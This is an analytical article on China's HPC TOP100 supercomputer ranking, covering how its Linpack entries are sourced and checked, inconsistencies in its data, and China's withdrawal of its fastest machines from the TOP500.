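# The China HPC TOP100: what China's own supercomputer ranking shows and hides

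## What the list is and what it recorded from 2002 to 2019

The China HPC TOP100 (中国高性能计算机性能TOP100; HPC stands for high-performance computing) is an annual ranking of the hundred fastest supercomputers in mainland China. A small group of Chinese computer scientists and mathematicians has published it since 2002, usually in October or November. It ranks machines by their speed on one benchmark, Linpack, as does the TOP500, the international ranking published twice a year since 1993.

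For much of its history, readers abroad didn't need the China TOP100, because the TOP500 listed the same leading machines. Then China stopped submitting its strongest new machines to the TOP500, and the domestic list became a main public source on Chinese supercomputing. insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) used Google Translate to read the 2024 edition and found none of the exascale machines, capable of at least 10^18 operations per second, that observers widely believe China to have. LineShine, a Chinese machine, debuted in first place on the TOP500 in June 2026 with 2.198 exaflops, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Both rankings still showed China's best machines up to 2019, so the China TOP100 editions from those years are the baseline for interpreting the later ones.

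### Linpack, score, peak and efficiency

The HPL version of Linpack times a computer while it solves a dense system of n linear equations in n unknowns using 64-bit arithmetic. Solving the system by Gaussian elimination takes about (2/3)n³ additions and multiplications. Dividing that count by the running time gives the Linpack score (Rmax), measured in floating-point operations per second, or flops. A teraflops is 10^12 operations per second, a petaflops 10^15 and an exaflops 10^18. A system with ten million unknowns takes about 6.7 × 10^20 operations, or two hours at 93 petaflops. Real runs can take much longer. *State-of-the-Art Analysis and Perspectives of China HPC Development* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2011) reports that Japan's K computer took 29 hours and 28 minutes to post 10.51 petaflops in 2011.

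Peak speed (Rpeak) is calculated without running the machine. It is the speed the machine would reach if every arithmetic unit worked on every clock cycle. Sunway TaihuLight, which led the list from 2016 to 2019, has 40,960 processors with 260 cores each. Each processor has a peak of about 3.06 teraflops, so the machine's peak is 125.4 petaflops. It reached 93.0 petaflops on Linpack. Its efficiency, the Linpack score divided by the peak, is therefore 74.2 percent.

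Much of the missing quarter is time that arithmetic units spend waiting for data, and the network between processors matters a good deal. *2018年中国高性能计算机性能TOP100排行榜* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2018), the full 2018 edition, lists dozens of clusters from the Chinese maker Sugon. Those without accelerators (chips such as GPUs that speed up arithmetic) have efficiencies of 48 or 49 percent with 10-gigabit Ethernet and 60 to 71 percent with the faster InfiniBand. The columns in that edition are wrongly labelled as gigaflops, but the figures are in teraflops.

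Score and peak are easy to confuse. insideHPC took the 2024 leader's figure of 620 petaflops from the column headed "peak" and calculated that the machine would place fifth on the TOP500, which ranks by score.

### Publishers and compilers

The first edition, in 2002, was a TOP50. *State-of-the-Art Analysis and Perspectives of China HPC Development in 2019* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) credits it to the mathematical software branch (SAMSS) of the China Software Industry Association. The same paper calls the 2003 ranking a TOP100, so the list probably doubled in length in its second year. The compilers have not always made this distinction. *Perspectives of China's HPC system development* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2010) describes a report on the 100 most powerful systems going back to 2002.

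The China Computer Federation (CCF), the national society of computer scientists, took over the list gradually. In 2011 three bodies published it together: the software branch (SAMSS), which held the copyright; the CCF's committee on high-performance computing; and an evaluation center under the 863 program, a state high-technology program that had supported the work since 2004. The same three appear on the *2014 China TOP100 List of High Performance Computer* (SAMSS, 2014), and *State of the art analysis of China HPC 2015* (Yuan and Yao, 2015) still describes that year's ranking as a SAMSS release. By 2018 the title page no longer listed SAMSS, and the CCF committee was publishing the ranking with a committee of the China Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics. The lead therefore changed between the 2015 and 2018 editions.

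Sun Jiachang, Yuan Guoxing, Zhang Linbo and Zhang Yunquan signed the list in both 2011 and 2018. Zhang Yunquan, the list's regular contact, worked at the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and later at the academy's Institute of Computing Technology. Yuan Guoxing is at the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics in Beijing. Yuan Liang, also of the Institute of Computing Technology, joined later and handles the data analysis.

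The people who compile the list work in the field they rank. By the time of the 2019 edition, Zhang Yunquan was also director of the National Supercomputing Center in Jinan, which housed the tenth-ranked machine. The paper analyzing that edition declares no conflict of interest.

According to the 2011 slides of Zhang and colleagues, buyers in China consulted the ranking when choosing machines and judging bids, and researchers cited it in grant applications. The compilers also discussed each year's results with Hans Meuer and Jack Dongarra of the TOP500, whose website released the 2014 edition in English in a notice titled *Chinas 2014 HPC TOP100 list in English*. In *Review and perspectives of 10 years China HPC TOP100* (2012), Zhang, Yuan and colleagues defended keeping Linpack as the yardstick. They also considered adding the share of Linpack runs that a machine completes, as a measure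 of reliability.

### The machines in first place

Zhang and colleagues chart the highest, lowest and average scores for every edition from 2002 to 2019. The table gives their figures, in teraflops, for 2019 and for the years in which one of the best-known machines first took the lead.

| Edition | First-placed machine | First place | Average | Last place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Lenovo DeepComp 1800 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
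| 2003 | Lenovo DeepComp 6800 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 2004 | Dawning 4000A | 8 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 2008 | Dawning 5000A | 181 | 10.4 | 3.3 |
| 2009 | Tianhe-1 | 563 | 22.0 | 6.8 |
| 2010 | Tianhe-1A | 2,507 | 60.8 | 9.6 |
| 2013 | Tianhe-2 | 33,863 | 573.1 | 89.1 |
| 2016 | Sunway TaihuLight | 93,015 | 1,979.2 | 529.0 |
| 2019 | Sunway TaihuLight | 93,015 | 3,471.0 | 1,556.0 |

Chinese makers submitted no Linpack results to the TOP500 before 2002. The DeepComp 1800 entered the list in November 2002 in 43rd place. A year later the DeepComp 6800 came 14th, and China Daily's *DeepComp 6800 world's 14th fastest supercomputer* (2003) noted that every machine ahead of it was American or Japanese. The Dawning 4000A, in Shanghai, reached tenth place in June 2004.

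Growth then slowed. The top score was about 10 teraflops in 2005 and 2006, when the leader was most likely an IBM machine at the national weather bureau, and it rose to 19 in 2007. In 2008 the Dawning 5000A raised the top score more than ninefold and placed tenth on the November TOP500. It ran Windows, and Microsoft's *Windows HPC Server 2008 cracks Top 10 in Top 500 list* (2008) described it as the fastest machine outside the United States.

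The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) built the Tianhe machines. Tianhe-1A paired 14,336 Intel processors with 7,168 Nvidia GPUs and gave China its first number one on the TOP500, in November 2010. The K computer overtook it in June 2011, but Tianhe-1A still led in China through 2012. Tianhe-2 followed in June 2013 and stayed first in the world for six lists. TaihuLight, which uses Chinese-designed processors, replaced it in June 2016 and led four lists before the American machines Summit and Sierra passed it in 2018. TaihuLight was still third in November 2019.

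The compilers see this history as alternating bursts and plateaus. They reckon that the plateau after Tianhe-2 should have ended in 2015, but that American export restrictions extended it by a year. The restrictions targeted NUDT and the national supercomputing centers in Changsha, Tianjin and Guangzhou, according to Liu and Wei's (2015) Global Times report, *超算排行榜中国接连创纪录 美仍是超算第一强国*. Zhang Yunquan told them that the embargo might delay two 100-petaflops-class machines.

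A single machine can badly distort the average, as Tianhe-2 did in 2013, when it supplied 59 percent of the total. The last-place score is a steadier measure of how supercomputing spread through the country. It rose from 6.8 teraflops in 2009 to 1,556 in 2019, doubling about every fifteen months.

In these years, the top machine on the China TOP100 was also China's highest entry on the TOP500, with the same or nearly the same score. Further down, the two rankings could differ widely. The last machine on the China TOP100 of November 2014 scored 206.2 teraflops. The cutoff for the TOP500 of June 2015 was 165.1 teraflops, so all hundred Chinese machines were fast enough to qualify, but that list included only 37 systems in China. Six months later, the TOP500 included 109, according to its *Highlights* (2015).

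Zhang Yunquan told Liu and Wei that the Chinese entry threshold had passed the TOP500's for the first time in 2015, and that the TOP500 had begun to take in more internet and cloud systems. But his own series puts the threshold crossing at least a year earlier. Dai Rong of Sugon said in the same article that makers had started to care about the TOP500 and were submitting a backlog of machines from previous years. This simpler reason explains the numbers better. Well before anyone held back the fastest machines, China's presence on the TOP500 depended on what its makers chose to submit.

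### The 2019 edition

The hundred machines on the November 2019 list had a combined Linpack score of 347.1 petaflops, 13 percent more than the year before. Growth had been 37 percent in the previous edition. TaihuLight and Tianhe-2A, an upgrade of Tianhe-2 that replaced its Intel accelerators with Chinese ones, accounted for 154.5 petaflops, nearly half the total. Tianhe-2A scored 61.4 petaflops out of a theoretical peak of 100.7.

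The third machine, a Lenovo cluster at an unnamed "network company", scored 3.1 petaflops, about a twentieth of Tianhe-2A's score. Lenovo had built all the machines from third to eighth place, five of them for unnamed network companies. Tianhe-1A, by then nine years old, still ranked ninth.

The Chinese list had a higher entry threshold than the TOP500 (1,556 teraflops against 1,142) and a higher average (3.47 petaflops against 3.29). Zhang and colleagues stress both comparisons, but neither proves much. The TOP500 of that month included 228 systems in China, so the hundredth-fastest Chinese machine was bound to be faster than the slowest machine on the TOP500. Without its two fastest systems, the Chinese list's average falls to just under 2 petaflops.

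Sugon and Lenovo made 39 systems each and Inspur made 14. Huawei, NUDT and the National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology, which built TaihuLight, made the other eight. None of the hundred came from a foreign company, whereas in 2011 foreign companies had made 49, including 35 from IBM. Dell submitted a machine at Wuhan University, but its score of 1,403 teraflops was too low to make the list.

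Part of this shift came from Lenovo buying IBM's line of servers with Intel-type processors. The 2014 edition already lists the maker of many systems as "Lenovo (IBM)". Systems from Chinese makers could also use foreign chips, as did all six Lenovo clusters in the 2019 top ten, which ran on Intel processors.

Most of these computers did little traditional science. Internet and cloud services accounted for 34 percent of the systems, and big data and machine learning for 14 percent, compared with 16 percent for scientific computing and 11 percent for supercomputing centers. China led the TOP500 in number of systems, but the compilers warned that most of its machines there served internet companies.

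Their customers were often listed only as a "network company" or "information center", as they had been since at least the 2011 edition. But the two largest machines had full entries in 2019, with builder, site, processor type and processor count.

Three prototypes for exascale machines, from the builders of TaihuLight, from NUDT and from Sugon, took fourth, sixth and ninth place in 2018 with scores between 2.3 and 2.6 petaflops. Only the first, in Jinan, was still in the top ten a year later, in tenth place. In 2012 the compilers had expected a machine with a peak of one exaflops by 2017 or 2018 (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2012, *State-of-art analysis and perspectives of 2012 China HPC*). They now moved the date to 2020 or 2021, with 10 exaflops to follow in 2022 or 2023 and 100 exaflops in 2024 or 2025, and added that the real machines would probably come out a year or two later.

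## How entries are gathered and how far the numbers can be trusted

The compilers of the China TOP100 collect most Linpack scores from manufacturers and mark each score with a letter for its origin. Sun and colleagues define five letters in the notes to the 2018 edition. The table gives these definitions and the number of entries with each letter in 2014 and 2018.

| Code | Origin of the Linpack score | 2014 | 2018 |
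|---|---|---|---|
| Q | The publishing society tested or spot-checked it, or a ministry-level appraisal accepted it | 4 | 3 |
| T | Copied from the TOP500 | 18 | 0 |
| C | Supplied by the manufacturer | 77 | 97 |
| U | Company statements or user questionnaires | 1 | 0 |
| S | Scaled from a larger machine of the same model on the TOP500 | 0 | 0 |

When users or manufacturers submit the figures, the compilers check only that they are plausible, and whoever submitted them remains responsible for their accuracy. Most peak performance figures come from questionnaires and are handled the same way.

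The three Q entries of 2018 were TaihuLight, Tianhe-2A and Tianhe-1A. Together they scored 157.0 petaflops, 51 percent of the total. For the other 97 entries, including the one in last place, the list relies on the manufacturers' own figures. This matters most for statistics that count machines, such as manufacturers' market shares and the mix of applications. Manufacturers also had a reason to submit many systems, because each year the compilers name a champion by number of systems.

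Even for a machine marked Q, the table doesn't show whether it went through a test, a spot check or a ministry-level appraisal. A ministry's approval of a machine that the state paid for is weaker evidence than an outside test. There is little doubt about the scores of these three machines, because the TOP500 had already published the same ones. The three exascale prototypes in the 2018 top ten were all marked C.

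In 2011, Zhang and colleagues used the same five codes and promised to raise the share of scores that the compilers helped to measure, as staff and resources allowed. SAMSS made a similar promise in 2014. By 2018, the notes no longer included the promise.

Scores copied from the TOP500 also disappeared as foreign makers lost their place on the list. In 2011, copied scores accounted for 23 of the first fifty entries, all for IBM or HP machines. Many C scores still match those in the TOP500, probably because the manufacturer sent the same numbers to both lists. For example, the Chinese list and TOP500 (2018) both give 1,418 teraflops and 30,240 cores for a Sugon machine in Xinjiang that ranked 60th in China in 2018.

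The compilers sometimes combine several identical machines at one site into a single entry, which they mark with a number after the letter in its code. The fifth-placed entry in 2011, an IBM system at a network company, had the code T12, so it apparently combined twelve smaller clusters. No entry in 2018 had such a number. The notes to the 2018 edition contain another rule, absent in 2011 and 2014, that the list includes only the highest-scoring of similar machines with the same user, maker and region. The China TOP100 is therefore not strictly a list of the country's hundred fastest machines.

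Anonymous customers make this rule hard to check. In 2019, Lenovo clusters with 72,000, 68,000 and 64,000 cores took fifth, sixth and eighth place, each at a "network company". TOP500 lists clusters with the same chips, core counts and scores, all at a customer called "Service Provider T". The rule should have removed two of the three unless they were in different regions.

### Accelerators missing from the table

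Readers can test some entries with arithmetic, because peak depends only on the type and number of chips. A core of Intel's Xeon Gold 6148 can complete 32 additions or multiplications per clock cycle and runs at 2.4 billion cycles a second, so its peak is 76.8 gigaflops (billions of operations per second). The Lenovo cluster ranked 39th in 2018 has 32,600 such cores and a listed peak of 2,504 teraflops, which is also 76.8 gigaflops per core.

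The figures for the cluster one place above it don't match. The entry lists 5,904 Xeon Gold 6140 cores and a peak of 2,731 teraflops, which is 463 gigaflops per core, but this chip can reach only 73.6 gigaflops per core. Either a figure is wrong or the machine has accelerators that the entry leaves out.

Accelerators explain the gap almost exactly. The cores would fill 164 servers with two 18-core processors each, and those processors supply 434.5 teraflops. Two Nvidia V100 GPUs per server, at 7 teraflops each, would add 2,296, for a total of 2,730.5, which rounds to the published peak. The same calculation gives the published peak, to the nearest teraflop, for six other Lenovo entries (ranks 43, 45, 51, 52, 58 and 89).

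One of these machines, the cluster ranked 58th in China, has a page in the TOP500 database. The TOP500 entry, *ThinkSystem SD530, Xeon Gold 6140 18C 2.3GHz, Infiniband EDR, NVIDIA Tesla V100*, matches it in processor, network and score, and includes the missing GPUs in its title. Its count of 28,224 cores equals 5,184 processor cores plus 288 GPUs with 80 processing units each. The TOP500's peak is about 3 percent lower, perhaps because Lenovo assumed a different clock speed.

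The same omission explains why two Sugon machines at the China Meteorological Administration, ranked 5 and 7 in 2018, seem to break the rule on similar machines. The Chinese table describes them identically, down to the 3,008 processors, but the higher-ranked one has 2,688 more cores and 226 teraflops more peak performance, which is what 48 Nvidia P100 GPUs would add. TOP500 lists P100s in that machine and none in the other. The Chinese table also left out the V100 GPUs in the seventh-placed system of 2019, a Lenovo cluster at an "information center".

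The compilers of the 2018 table evidently knew more about the machines than they printed. Only 20 entries mention an accelerator, but Zhang and colleagues, in their analysis of the 2019 edition, counted 30 accelerated systems for 2018. The seven Lenovo clusters and the meteorological machine account for eight of the other ten.

Comparisons of core counts between makers can also be off by a factor of five or more, because makers count cores differently. Sugon's figure for the Xinjiang machine includes 26,880 GPU processing units as well as 3,360 processor cores, while Lenovo counted only processor cores.

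### Scores that fall on a smooth curve

Eight Lenovo entries in 2018 use 25-gigabit Ethernet and the Xeon Gold 6133, a 20-core chip that runs at 2.5 gigahertz according to ServeTheHome. All eight belong to unnamed network companies.

| Rank | Cores | Score (teraflops) | Peak (teraflops) | Efficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 43,200 | 1,831 | 3,456 | 53.0 |
| 37 | 38,400 | 1,639 | 3,072 | 53.4 |
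| 40 | 37,600 | 1,608 | 3,008 | 53.5 |
| 47 | 36,000 | 1,552 | 2,880 | 53.9 |
| 50 | 35,200 | 1,522 | 2,816 | 54.0 |
| 53 | 34,400 | 1,493 | 2,752 | 54.2 |
| 56 | 33,600 | 1,462 | 2,688 | 54.4 |
| 68 | 30,000 | 1,320 | 2,400 | 55.0 |

Efficiency normally falls as a cluster grows, because the processors spend more time communicating, but the fall here looks suspiciously even. Results from separate machines tend to vary a little because of differences in tuning, memory and faulty parts. For example, six Sugon clusters on the same list share another Intel chip, the Xeon E5-2630v4, and 10-gigabit Ethernet. Their efficiency drops from 48.9 percent at 72,800 cores to 48.2 percent at 92,000, then rises to 48.7 percent at 116,600.

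Lenovo may have measured a few sizes and calculated the rest. It isn't difficult to extrapolate Linpack scores from other systems with the same servers and network. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood describes how to do it and wrote a script that does it for clusters of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. But the smooth series doesn't prove that Lenovo did this, because one team could also get such a series by tuning nearly identical clusters or by running Linpack on differently sized parts of one large installation. The source code C doesn't settle the question either, because it shows only who sent a score, not how they got it.

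The scores in an older case are much harder to explain as real measurements. In 2014, seven Lenovo (IBM) entries with the Xeon E5-2670 had between 50,848 and 77,328 cores, and every one scored 5.635 gigaflops per core. Three entries with the older Xeon E5649 had the same score per core, although that chip has half the peak per core. Real runs on two generations of chips would be very unlikely to agree to four digits. Someone almost certainly multiplied a fixed figure by the number of cores.

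All ten of those scores have the code T, so the compilers took them from the TOP500. The TOP500 also lists more systems in the Gold 6133 series, with 60,000 to 72,000 cores and 51 percent efficiency. It lists seven other Lenovo systems at Service Provider T with a later chip, the Xeon Gold 6233, each with exactly 960 fewer cores than the one before. If Lenovo calculated its scores, then calculated scores got onto both lists.

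### A machine from 2010 with a 2018 date

The 2018 list almost certainly gives the wrong installation year, 2018, for the machine ranked 76th, a Sugon system at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen. The machine has 9,280 Intel Xeon X5650 processors and 4,640 Nvidia C2050 GPUs, with a score of 1,271 teraflops and a peak of 2,983. Nebulae, which Sugon built for the same center, had the same chips and score when it took second place on the TOP500 in June 2010. It is very unlikely that anyone built a new machine from eight-year-old chips and got exactly the same result.

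In 2011 and 2014, the compilers had instead listed Nebulae at 749.2 teraflops, with an installation year of 2011. At 1,271 teraflops, it would have ranked second in China in 2011 instead of fourth. The compilers don't explain the change in their 2018 notes.

Copying errors also got past the plausibility check. A Sugon cluster ranked 57th in 2014 is listed with the same peak as the Lenovo machine ranked 49th, 1,622.6 teraflops, but the Sugon cluster's chips add up to about 456 teraflops. The list therefore gives its efficiency as 15.3 percent when it was really about 54 percent, close to that of its sister machines.

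### How the TOP500 checks its entries

The TOP500 also depends on what manufacturers and sites send in, but its published rules are stricter. Entrants must solve the equations in 64-bit arithmetic by LU factorization with partial pivoting, a form of Gaussian elimination. They may not use shortcuts such as Strassen's faster matrix multiplication or solving at lower precision and then refining the answer. The notes to the China TOP100 set no such conditions, although Zhang and colleagues write that the ranking follows international practice in using HPL.

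The TOP500's organizers draw a random sample from the 500 systems and ask whoever supplied the data to put them in contact with the site. They may verify any result themselves and remove invalid ones. They exclude machines assembled only to run Linpack, and they limit the systems a vendor keeps at its own sites to 5 percent of that vendor's installed performance. They use the sample to judge the quality of the list as a whole, so an individual entry may still be listed without anyone contacting the site.

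The TOP500 list has also included estimates. According to TOP500, its compilers sometimes filled in a missing score by interpolating between two measured sizes, scaling by clock speed or using the score of the next smaller system. The last method normally understates the machine's performance. Scores marked S on China's list should usually be too low as well, because a large machine tends to be less efficient than a small one of the same model.

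Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015) write in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* that they insisted in principle on measured scores to keep out "outlandish" estimates for systems that didn't work reliably or didn't exist. They include the China TOP100 among national lists that largely follow their guidelines. The organizers concede in TOP500's *Introduction and Objectives* that "errors are bound to exist".

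TOP500 system pages can include the size of the problem solved, which helps readers check whether a result is plausible. For the Lenovo cluster ranked 58th in China, the page lists 1,662,720 equations. A matrix of that size fills 22 terabytes of memory, or about 154 gigabytes per server, and solving the equations at 1.44 petaflops takes about 35 minutes. Both the memory and the time are reasonable for such a machine. The China TOP100 tables have no column for problem size, so readers can't repeat this check on machines that appear only in that list.

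### Continuity and the later editions

There is a good case for using the list despite these faults. The errors are visible because the compilers published full tables, with chips, core counts and source codes, and they asked readers for corrections. Most of the peaks that look strange are right once the missing GPUs are included. The compilers have also stayed much the same. *State of the art analysis of China HPC 2024* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) and *State of the art analysis of China HPC 2025* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) both still list Zhang Yunquan and Yuan Guoxing as authors. This continuity makes it easier to compare one year with the next, even where the absolute figures are uncertain.

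It is less clear whether the compilers still apply the 2018 rules. Zhang and colleagues left the source codes out of their table of the 2019 top ten. *China Publishes Its Own Top 100 Supercomputer List*, in Tom's Hardware, reproduces the top five of the 2023 edition, also without the codes, so readers can't tell whether anyone outside the manufacturer tested the unnamed system in first place. They can still check the arithmetic. The fifth machine's score of 87.04 petaflops and peak of 160 give an efficiency of 54.4 percent, but the 2023 table lists 51.2 percent, which would be correct for a peak of 170.

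## What the list showed after China stopped submitting its best machines to the TOP500

China left the TOP500 in stages, and published dates for its departure range from 2017 to 2023. The earliest date, given by insideHPC, is wrong, because TOP500 announced in November 2017 that China had overtaken the United States in number of systems. China's lead was still growing two years later. TOP500 (2019) counted 227 systems in China in November 2019, up from 219 in June, while China Daily's *China extends lead in quantity of Top500 supercomputers* gives 228.

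New machines at the top were the first to go missing from the list. In its November 2021 highlights, TOP500 mentioned reports of several exaflop-level Chinese systems and said that none had submitted a Linpack result. TaihuLight and Tianhe-2A stayed on the list but had fallen to 15th and 24th by November 2024, when every Chinese entry was below 100 petaflops, according to Data Center Dynamics.

China's ordinary clusters disappeared from the list more slowly. According to insideHPC's *Fugaku Stays on Top of Top500 Supercomputer List* (2021), the number of Chinese systems fell from 212 in November 2020 to 186 in June 2021, fewer than the organizers had expected. It was 173 in June 2022. In June 2023 it dropped from 162 to 134, and TechSpot reports that China had added just one system. TechPowerUp (2023) gives 104 for November 2023, and Data Center Dynamics gives 63 for November 2024.

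A country that stops submitting machines gradually loses places on the list, because the entry threshold keeps rising. The slowest machine on the November 2021 list had been 433rd six months earlier, so 67 systems had dropped off in half a year. China's falling totals therefore lag behind its decision to stop submitting. The best estimates are that it stopped submitting its fastest machines in 2021 and nearly everything else in about 2023. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* also gives 2021 for the fastest machines.

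### Export restrictions and the reasons for silence

The American restrictions of 2015 had already cut NUDT and three national centers off from Intel's best processors. South China Morning Post's *China expands its share of fastest supercomputers* reported that the Trump administration put Sugon and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology on the Entity List in 2019. Organizations on that list need a US government license to buy American technology. In April 2021 the Commerce Department added seven more supercomputing organizations, including the center in Wuxi that houses TaihuLight. The US tightened its export rules again in 2022.

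The most direct explanation for the missing submissions comes second-hand from Jack Dongarra of the TOP500, who told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that Chinese colleagues had said they were not permitted to submit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*. South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place* quotes a Chinese scientist who said anonymously in 2022 that the supply of data to the TOP500 had "halted indefinitely" because of "trade frictions" with the United States. It also cites a commentary from the same week in Global Times, a Communist Party tabloid, which warned that Chinese companies that excelled on the TOP500 risked American blacklisting. The science ministry, which supervises the field, didn't immediately respond to the Post's questions.

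None of this shows whether there was a single order, or who gave it. In the South China Morning Post article *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*, Zhou Yu, a geographer at Vassar College who studies China's technology industry, doubted that there was one because some Chinese universities were still sending in data.

Zhang Yunquan, who compiles the China TOP100, explained the falling numbers differently. In Global Times' *Chinese supercomputers hold onto supremacy despite US squeeze* (2021), he said American pressure would "certainly" hurt the sector's performance and growth, and he expected China's count to fall further that year. Most of the experts in that article blamed a shortage of advanced chips. One, Xiang Ligang, thought some institutions might also have become less willing to share data for fear of sanctions.

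China was still building fast computers while adding almost none to the TOP500. Tom's Hardware found that 21 of the top fifty machines in the 2023 China TOP100 dated from 2021 or later. These newer machines are evidence against a chip shortage as the reason for the missing entries. A shortage could explain fewer Intel clusters, but not the absence of machines built from Chinese processors.

Other explanations are guesses by outsiders. In June 2021 Dongarra said China was holding back for political reasons, but he called this a guess, and the TOP500's organizers said they had no definitive proof. Later that year the trade publication The Next Platform asked the people who lead high-performance computing at national laboratories in the United States, Japan and Europe about China's reasons. Some of its sources suspected that China didn't want to take first place only to lose it within months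 to the American machine Frontier. Another suggestion was that China wanted to devalue the ranking by leaving it.

The Next Platform's contact at a Chinese facility complained in April 2021 that the engineers' work would go unrecognized abroad. That was a month after the reported benchmark runs and two months before the next TOP500 list, so someone had already decided to keep the results quiet.

Fear of sanctions explains the withdrawal better than the other theories do, although NUDT and the Wuxi center were already under restrictions by the June 2021 list. Keeping quiet could do little for them, but it could still protect their suppliers and any institutions that Washington had not yet restricted.

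### OceanLight and Tianhe-3

The best-documented missing machines are OceanLight, the successor to TaihuLight, and NUDT's Tianhe-3. Both became known abroad largely through papers submitted for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for scientific work on supercomputers. Explaining the results required describing the hardware, so the papers contain much of what a TOP500 entry would have shown, except the Linpack score.

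*Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021) describes a simulation of a random quantum circuit on 107,520 of OceanLight's SW26010P processors. Each processor has 390 cores in six groups, each with one managing core and an eight-by-eight grid of computing cores, so the simulation used 41,932,800 cores. *Kilometer-Level Coupled Modeling Using 40 Million Cores* (2024), a paper on climate simulation, gives a peak of 14 teraflops per node, and each node has one processor. The peak for 107,520 processors is therefore 1.505 exaflops, in line with the 1.5 exaflops given in *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026).

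That last paper also covers Tianhe-3, but its figures for that machine are less consistent. It reports more than 110,000 nodes, each with one MT-3000 processor of up to 11.5 teraflops, and a peak of 1.6 exaflops. But 110,000 such processors would reach only 1.27 exaflops, and 1.6 exaflops would take about 139,000. The actual node count may be well above 110,000.

An earlier machine from the Tianhe-3 project did appear on an international ranking. Graph500, which tests how fast computers search large networks of data, lists a "Tianhe Exascale Prototype Upgrade System" in Tianjin in first place and gives its year as 2021. The machine had only 2,048 nodes.

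The Linpack scores of the full machines are much less certain than their existence. The Next Platform reported in October 2021 that both had run Linpack that March and exceeded one exaflops. David Kahaner, director of the Asian Technology Information Program, has put OceanLight at 1.05 exaflops sustained out of a peak of 1.3, and Tianhe-3 at 1.3 out of 1.7. His peak for OceanLight is lower than the one in the scientific papers. But Ling's *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries* quotes Dongarra as saying, after visiting Beijing in 2023, that the Chinese "have not run the benchmarks".

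Dongarra thought then that three exascale machines might be running. Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024* attributes to him an estimate of at least three machines of Chinese design, at 1.3 to 1.7 exaflops, and another of 2 exaflops with processors from Hygon, a Chinese maker of x86 chips. Nobody in China has confirmed these estimates. They are based on papers and conversations, and the article doesn't make clear whether the figures are peak speeds or Linpack scores.

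### The editions from 2020 to 2025

If the accounts of OceanLight and Tianhe-3 are right, the compilers' 2019 forecast of a machine with a peak of one exaflops came true on time, though neither machine appeared on their list.

The China HPC TOP100 had long kept customers anonymous, but in 2019 it still named the maker of every machine. By 2023, four of the top five entries gave the maker only as "server provider" and described the processor in general terms. The table shows the top five, with figures from Tom's Hardware. The last column is peak performance divided by the number of cores.

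| Place | Processor as listed | Installed | Score (petaflops) | Peak (petaflops) | Cores | Listed efficiency (%) | Peak per core (gigaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heterogeneous many-core | 2023 | 487.94 | 620 | 15,974,400 | 78.7 | 38.8 |
| 2 | CPU+GPU heterogeneous many-core | 2022 | 208.26 | 390 | 460,000 | 53.4 | 848 |
| 3 | CPU+GPU heterogeneous many-core | 2021 | 125.04 | 240 | 285,000 | 52.1 | 842 |
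| 4 | Sunway SW26010 (TaihuLight) | 2016 | 93.02 | 125.4 | 10,649,600 | 74.2 | 11.8 |
| 5 | CPU+GPU heterogeneous many-core | 2021 | 87.04 | 160 | 190,000 | 51.2 | 842 |

None of the unnamed machines was installed before 2021, so TaihuLight most likely still led the list in 2020. The 125-petaflops machine would have overtaken it in 2021 if the compilers listed it that year.

By 2022 all three unnamed GPU machines were almost certainly on the list. The average score rose 55 percent between the 2022 and 2023 editions, and the 2023 total was 1,398 petaflops, so the 2022 total must have been about 902. The new top-ranked machine accounts for 488 of the 496 petaflops gained. If even the smallest of the GPU machines had also been new in 2023, the total would have risen by another 87 petaflops. Makers' names therefore disappeared from the top of the list in 2021 or 2022, around the time that China's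 fastest new machines did not appear on the TOP500.

Trends in the list's total and average performance now depend mostly on four machines whose makers are secret. Three of them, the GPU machines, supplied about three quarters of the list's growth between 2019 and 2022. In 2023 those three and the new leader made up 65 percent of total performance. The other 96 machines had a combined 490 petaflops, including 154 from TaihuLight and Tianhe-2A.

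Tom's Hardware classes 72 percent of the 2023 entries as anonymous, although many of these still name the maker. Lenovo had 43 systems, all with Intel processors, and Inspur had 24. *State-of-the-Art Analysis and Perspectives of China HPC Development in 2023* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) says that competition between these two had replaced a three-way contest with Sugon. Sugon's older machines may have dropped off the list, or the company may have stopped putting its name to new ones after the US government blacklisted it. Dell was back on the list, which had included no foreign makers in 2019.

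The list barely changed in 2024. Total performance rose from 1.398 to 1.406 exaflops, and the top five stayed the same. Tom's Hardware and Data Center Dynamics report no new systems, but insideHPC reports two: a 7.9-petaflops Intel machine in 13th place and a 3.2-petaflops system in 57th place at the Beijing Super Cloud Computing Center. insideHPC is probably right, because it gives ranks and details, and two machines of that size would roughly account for the increase in the total.

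It is hard to believe that Chinese supercomputing changed as little in a year as the list did. In December 2023 the national center in Guangzhou unveiled a new machine, Tianhe Xingyi, which it said far outperformed Tianhe-2. The 2024 list still showed the center's old Tianhe-2A in sixth place, and neither of the new entries that insideHPC found could be Tianhe Xingyi. By Kahaner's figures, OceanLight and Tianhe-3 together would have a Linpack score of 2.35 exaflops, well above the combined score of all hundred machines on the list.

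The unnamed machine from 2023 led the list for a third year in the November 2025 edition. Exascale machines first entered the list a year later, after China had returned to the top of the TOP500 with LineShine.

### What the unnamed leader probably is

The leader's entry omits the machine's maker and chip but lists 15,974,400 cores. A machine with as many processors as TaihuLight (40,960), each of OceanLight's newer 390-core type, would have exactly that many cores.

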